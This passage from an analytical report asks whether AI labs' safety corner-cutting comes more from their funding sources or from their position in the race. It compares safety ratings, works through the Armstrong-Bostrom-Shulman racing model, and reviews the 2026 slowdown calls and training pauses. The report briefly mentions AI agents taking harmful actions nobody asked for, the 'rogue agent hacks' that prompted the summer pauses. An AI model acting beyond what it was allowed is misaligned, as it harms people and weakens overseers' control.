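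Meta again shows how much a company can change under the same funding. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, it ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. The researchers had rewritten most of the questions by then, which may account for some of the drop. Meta later rose in the AI Safety Index, so its record on openness hasn't steadily declined.

### Do the ratings agree?

The table below uses the same grouping for all three ratings. A missing framework counts as zero, and the transparency figures exclude Z.ai because Wan and colleagues did not score it.

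| Rating | Independent | Big Tech | Founder-funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| SaferAI's framework ratings, December 2025 | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| Transparency index, December 2025 | 37% | 35% | 25% |

The order is the same in each rating, with a small gap between the first two groups and a larger one below them. But the first two ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when grading frameworks, although its own reviewers decided the grades. The order also depends on which companies the raters include. If the other companies in the transparency index are added, the large listed companies average 48% and the independent labs 43%, mainly because IBM scored 93%.

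The ratings also disagree about some companies. The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, but SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework described possible routes to a catastrophe more explicitly, while Google's wording more often left the company free to decide later. The index's reviewers also considered evidence outside the frameworks, including model tests and research.

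Google DeepMind, a Big Tech division, came first on a narrower measure. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman (2025), who ran the scorecard AI Lab Watch, rated how well seven companies were planning for dangerous AI. Google DeepMind received 26%, Anthropic 14%, and the other five 1% or less. OpenAI and Meta both received zero, which again shows how little the two labels predict.

Neither funding model has a clear advantage in counts of published safety research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published by five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The count includes no founder-funded lab and omits papers that appear only on Meta's website.

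Research output is also weak evidence of care before a release. A rich parent company can pay for a large research department while the product team rushes, as people at Google who objected to Bard found. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with serious problems that arise after a model's release, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical errors.

### Credit for openness and for answering

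Raters can grade only what they can see, so a careful company that discloses little may score badly. The five companies that answered the AI Safety Index's survey are also its top five. Answering probably raises a company's score, because it fills gaps in the public evidence and the survey response is itself one of the 37 indicators. But companies with better safety practices may also be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't show how much answering helps.

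The transparency index gives a better idea of the size of this effect. Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional score and invited corrections. Scores then rose by almost 10 points on average, several times the gap between independent labs and Big Tech divisions. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

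### Reviewers' judgment and real conduct

The AI Safety Index also depends on what its reviewers value. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed by more than the 0.14-point gap between the two larger groups. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A lab could test its models thoroughly and still reject that proposal.

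The institute stopped collecting evidence before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's slowdown, xAI's longer safety report and Anthropic's IPO, so the July scores don't measure how labs behaved under the pressures of the second half of the year.

The most serious weakness of these ratings as evidence about funding is that a company's conduct can differ from its policies. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues also took companies' frameworks at face value, and warn that this can overrate a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They cite Grok 4's missing model card as an example.

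A lab can weaken a safety promise without getting a lower grade. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between December and July, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat from its pause commitment had damaged frameworks across the industry. The framework was still the most detailed of the nine companies'. None of the three main ratings measures how many weeks a lab spent testing a model or whether managers overruled their safety staff, so a lab could halve its testing time and keep the same score.

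## Does a lab's place in the race explain more than its source of money?

Independent labs and Big Tech divisions get only slightly different safety ratings, and the people involved in hurried releases mostly blamed a competitor. So corner-cutting may depend more on whether a lab is ahead of, level with or behind its competitors than on where its money comes from. If so, a lab in a close race will take less care regardless of who funds it.

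### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe a team:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI. It lies between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precautions the team takes, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works safely if that team wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
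- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds another team's success. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1 it finds another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety precautions (c − s), and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

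Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of a safe success. B gets nothing if A wins, so it competes. To stop B from competing, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.6. B could then win only by taking no precautions at all, which would cause a disaster, so A wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

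If enmity is only 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.6. B could win with a safety of about 0.3, but letting A win is worth just as much to B (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. In this version, the danger depends on how close the second team is.

The result changes if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

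s = μ / (e × n),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
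| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting precautions. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

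Knowing where the teams stand also makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a competitor is close has a reason to cut precautions. Real labs know a lot about each other's released models from public tests but much less about models still in development, so they fall somewhere between the columns.

The model doesn't include funding. It also assumes that every team loses equally in a disaster, so a poor lab gains nothing from being unable to pay for the harm. But one lab's funding round could indirectly make another lab less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and treats capability as the product of a team's talent, money and other resources. If investors' money raised team B's capability from 0.6 to 0.8, team A's lead would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1, and with enmity at 1,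 A's safety would also fall by 0.2.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas real labs release several AI models a year and the second-best lab still has customers. Losing one round therefore probably harms a real lab less than losing the race harms team B.

### Leaders and laggards

In the model, whether leaders or laggards are more dangerous depends on what teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weaker teams take less care. With two teams and enmity at 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so a team at 0.9 chooses 0.45 and a team at 0.2 chooses 0.1. If everyone's capability is known, the leader always wins, so only its own precautions affect the risk. A leader far enough ahead can be completely careful and still win.

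*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In this later model, the players deploy early however large the possible catastrophe, because the first to deploy gains a large advantage and the fear of coming second destroys the value of waiting. One reason this can happen is that everyone shares the catastrophe, so a player that expects a competitor to go ahead gains little protection by holding back. The result departs from standard investment theory, which holds that firms should delay a costly, irreversible step when the outcome is very uncertain. It also contradicts many people's expectation that a large enough possible catastrophe would make any lab wait.

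Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a lab that is clearly ahead will use some of its lead for safety, while the later model predicts that it will keep hurrying if its fear of losing the lead is strong enough.

### Similar exceptions in four safety frameworks

Companies with different funding have similarly made their safety promises depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weaker pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving the goalposts". All four companies had added exceptions for competitors' actions to their frameworks within about six months, well before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy.

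| Company | Funding model | Date | When the company may do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | October 2024 | A competitor reaches the same danger level without equivalent protections |
| Meta | Big Tech | February 2025 | Existing tools already make the same attack possible |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech | February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections |
| OpenAI | Independent | April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

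OpenAI's exception had the most conditions. The company had to confirm what the other developer had done, publicly announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep stronger safeguards than that developer. Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of them might depend on others. Meta's exception was less direct. Meta assessed whether a model would enable an attack that people couldn't otherwise carry out, so a competitor's dangerous release could lower the assessed risk of Meta's model.

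These clauses resemble the process that Armstrong and colleagues suggest could lead to their result, in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others. The clauses are good evidence against the idea that only labs dependent on investors weaken their promises.

The exceptions are weaker evidence about a lab's place in the race. In early 2025 OpenAI was near the front and Meta was further back, yet both had an exception. That suggests being in a race at all mattered more than being ahead or behind. The companies may also have copied each other, or separately decided to include an exception because one lab's protections do little good if criminals can use another lab's model. Google DeepMind and Meta published their frameworks at nearly the same time because an AI summit in Paris was a week away.

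### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI progress across the industry. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. People at both independent labs and Big Tech divisions thus attributed the pressure not to slow down to competitors rather than investors. However, senior staff may find it easier to blame competitors than their own shareholders.

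On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI down. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face suggested that a more capable group of models could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
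2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with help from governments because some agreements would raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't slow anything down.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Together with the essay's author, they represented every funding model. But support required little of them, and each may have had a competitive reason to give it. A general slowdown would help a leader keep its position and might help a laggard catch up, depending on the rules. David Sacks, a former Trump official,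 dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Ma reported that Altman had suggested the leading companies might be close to announcing a pact. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Huamani and Chan (2026) named competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

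Hornstein reported that some startup customers disliked the idea as well (*Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*). A startup that builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT may fall behind its competitors if the model stops improving. That would put pressure on the lab through lost sales, even if its investors were perfectly patient.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early December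 the companies had announced no pact limiting how fast any of them could advance.

### Labs that slowed down alone

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Within months, both leading independent labs had slowed some of their work without an agreement.

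| Lab | What it delayed | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training of frontier models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | No incident |
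| Anthropic, announced 30 November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | No incident |

The summer pauses came after models had taken harmful actions that nobody had asked for (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In April, Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, rather than case-by-case decisions.

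Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of caution because no accident forced it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the meantime. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company's safety and security work wasn't good enough by January.

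The length of Anthropic's six-week delay fits the racing model fairly well. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. Amodei had applied the same reasoning to countries in September, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The bleaker racing model fits this case less well, because a lab that simply feared coming second would not have given up six weeks.

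Amodei also believes that a leading lab can make other labs more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Those companies then often become interested in the same practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

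### Why 14 days instead of 60?

Amodei recommended that the law bar companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The difference illustrates how hard it is to separate the influence of competitors from that of investors. The Straits Times connects the shorter wait with investor pressure, while *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) attributes it to Anthropic's refusal to wait longer unless its competitors do too.

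Competition between labs seems to explain the pressure to cut safety corners better than their sources of money do. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay Anthropic's future products too, so a company worried only about its own next few quarters would have little reason to ask for one. Such a law would remove the risk that other labs pull ahead during the wait. But a lab loses nothing by asking for a law until it passes, and investors might accept a delay more readily if it applied to every lab.

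Häggström thinks the competitive argument is no excuse. He calculates that if six more generations of models would put AI beyond Anthropic's control, six waits of 14 days would delay that by only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He is objecting more to Anthropic's ethics than to the racing explanation, since he agrees that Anthropic is holding out for its competitors to join in.

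### Firms whose position changed

One way to separate the effect of a lab's place in the race from that of its funding is to look at firms whose place changed while their source of money stayed the same. Google is the clearest case. It sped up its product reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success, though search advertising paid for its AI work both before and after.

Both parts of the racing model predict Google's faster reviews, because ChatGPT cut Google's apparent lead and revealed how good a competitor's product was. The reviews sped up before the Bard error, which rules out the common objection that Google was reacting to its share price after that error.

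Money may still have mattered, because ChatGPT threatened Google's future search revenue even though it didn't change Google's funding model. The case therefore shows that a change of position in the race can make a well-funded lab less careful, but not that an independent lab in the same position would have behaved the same way.

Meta's case is less clear. Advertising paid for its AI work throughout, while its position in the race got worse after the disappointing release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Its safety record was mixed, although it should have declined if falling behind always made a lab careless. Meta ranked low for transparency, but its score in the AI Safety Index rose, and California's new law may partly explain the rise. Meta had also loosened its chatbot rules before Llama 4, when its position was better.

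Judging by Google and Meta, a particular threat seems to matter more than a lab's general ranking. Google hurried when ChatGPT threatened its main business, and Meta loosened its rules for a product it was afraid of missing out on. After Llama 4, Meta could publish more about its safety work without losing users or slowing down.

### A firm whose funding changed

The opposite test needs a firm that changed its source of money but kept its place in the race, and Anthropic comes closest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as already ahead in September 2026, and it was still near the front when its shares began trading on 19 November.

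Anthropic announced the six-week delay and the waiting period eleven days after the listing, which would be surprising if a daily share price had made it hurry. The shares had just had a bad week, dipping below the IPO price of $83. In early trading on the day of the announcement they were up about 8%, at $98.85, so investors showed no sign of alarm.

This is weak evidence about the effect of going public. Anthropic had planned to begin the training in November, so it may have decided on the delay before it went public. The founders control a majority of the general vote, the IPO had just raised a very large sum, and a delay at the start of training won't affect sales for months. The price rise may also have had other causes.

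The two tests also provide very unequal evidence. Researchers can follow Google for four years after ChatGPT, but by early December Anthropic had been a listed company for only about two weeks. The lack of a visible change at Anthropic is therefore very weak evidence, though Google's response does provide some. More useful evidence will come in January. If Anthropic ends the delay soon after a competitor releases a stronger model, the race will look like the cause. If it ends the delay after its shares fall, with no important launch by a competitor, the stock market will look like the more likely cause.

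### When a lab needs both money and a lead

A lab's source of money and its place in the race may not be separate explanations, because a lab that has to raise money needs to look competitive. If a competitor's new model lowers the lab's valuation, the lab has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. A Big Tech division that loses the same lead may lose customers, but it doesn't have to sell shares at a lower price.

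A lab's place in the race can also determine how it pays for its work. DeepSeek took outside money after a competitor's model reportedly alarmed it, and OpenAI moved away from donations because competing would cost far more than donors gave. A later change in safety at such a lab shouldn't be attributed entirely to the new investors, because competition led the lab to seek them. Karpf treats competition and the need for investment as one pressure, describing companies in an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash".

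*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that over about two weeks in June 2026, both labs warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares. This timing is consistent with a race for customers as well as for investors' money.

If the two pressures reinforce each other, a lab should be least careful when it is slipping behind and also needs money. The report's main cases fit into four groups:

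| | Ahead or about level | Losing ground |
|---|---|---|
| **No urgent need for outside money** | Anthropic, November 2026: delays training by at least six weeks | Google, early 2023: speeds up reviews and overrules a risk evaluation |
| **Expects to raise money soon** | OpenAI, May 2024: fits its GPT-4o tests into a week | OpenAI, December 2025: releases GPT-5.2 although some staff want more time |

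Google's case shows that falling behind can push a lab to cut safety corners even without pressure from outside investors. OpenAI's GPT-4o tests suggest that labs in the lead aren't always cautious, though OpenAI didn't feel secure in its lead because Google's conference was approaching. The worst conduct should come from labs that are behind and also depend on outside money. OpenAI was in that position with GPT-5.2, but there is no public evidence that it dropped safety tests for that model.

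With one case in each group, the table can't measure how much each pressure adds. The dangers also became much easier to see between 2023 and late 2026, which may explain some of Anthropic's greater caution. The evidence still suggests that competition is the immediate reason for most hurried releases. Funding affects how much a lab stands to lose by letting a competitor release first.
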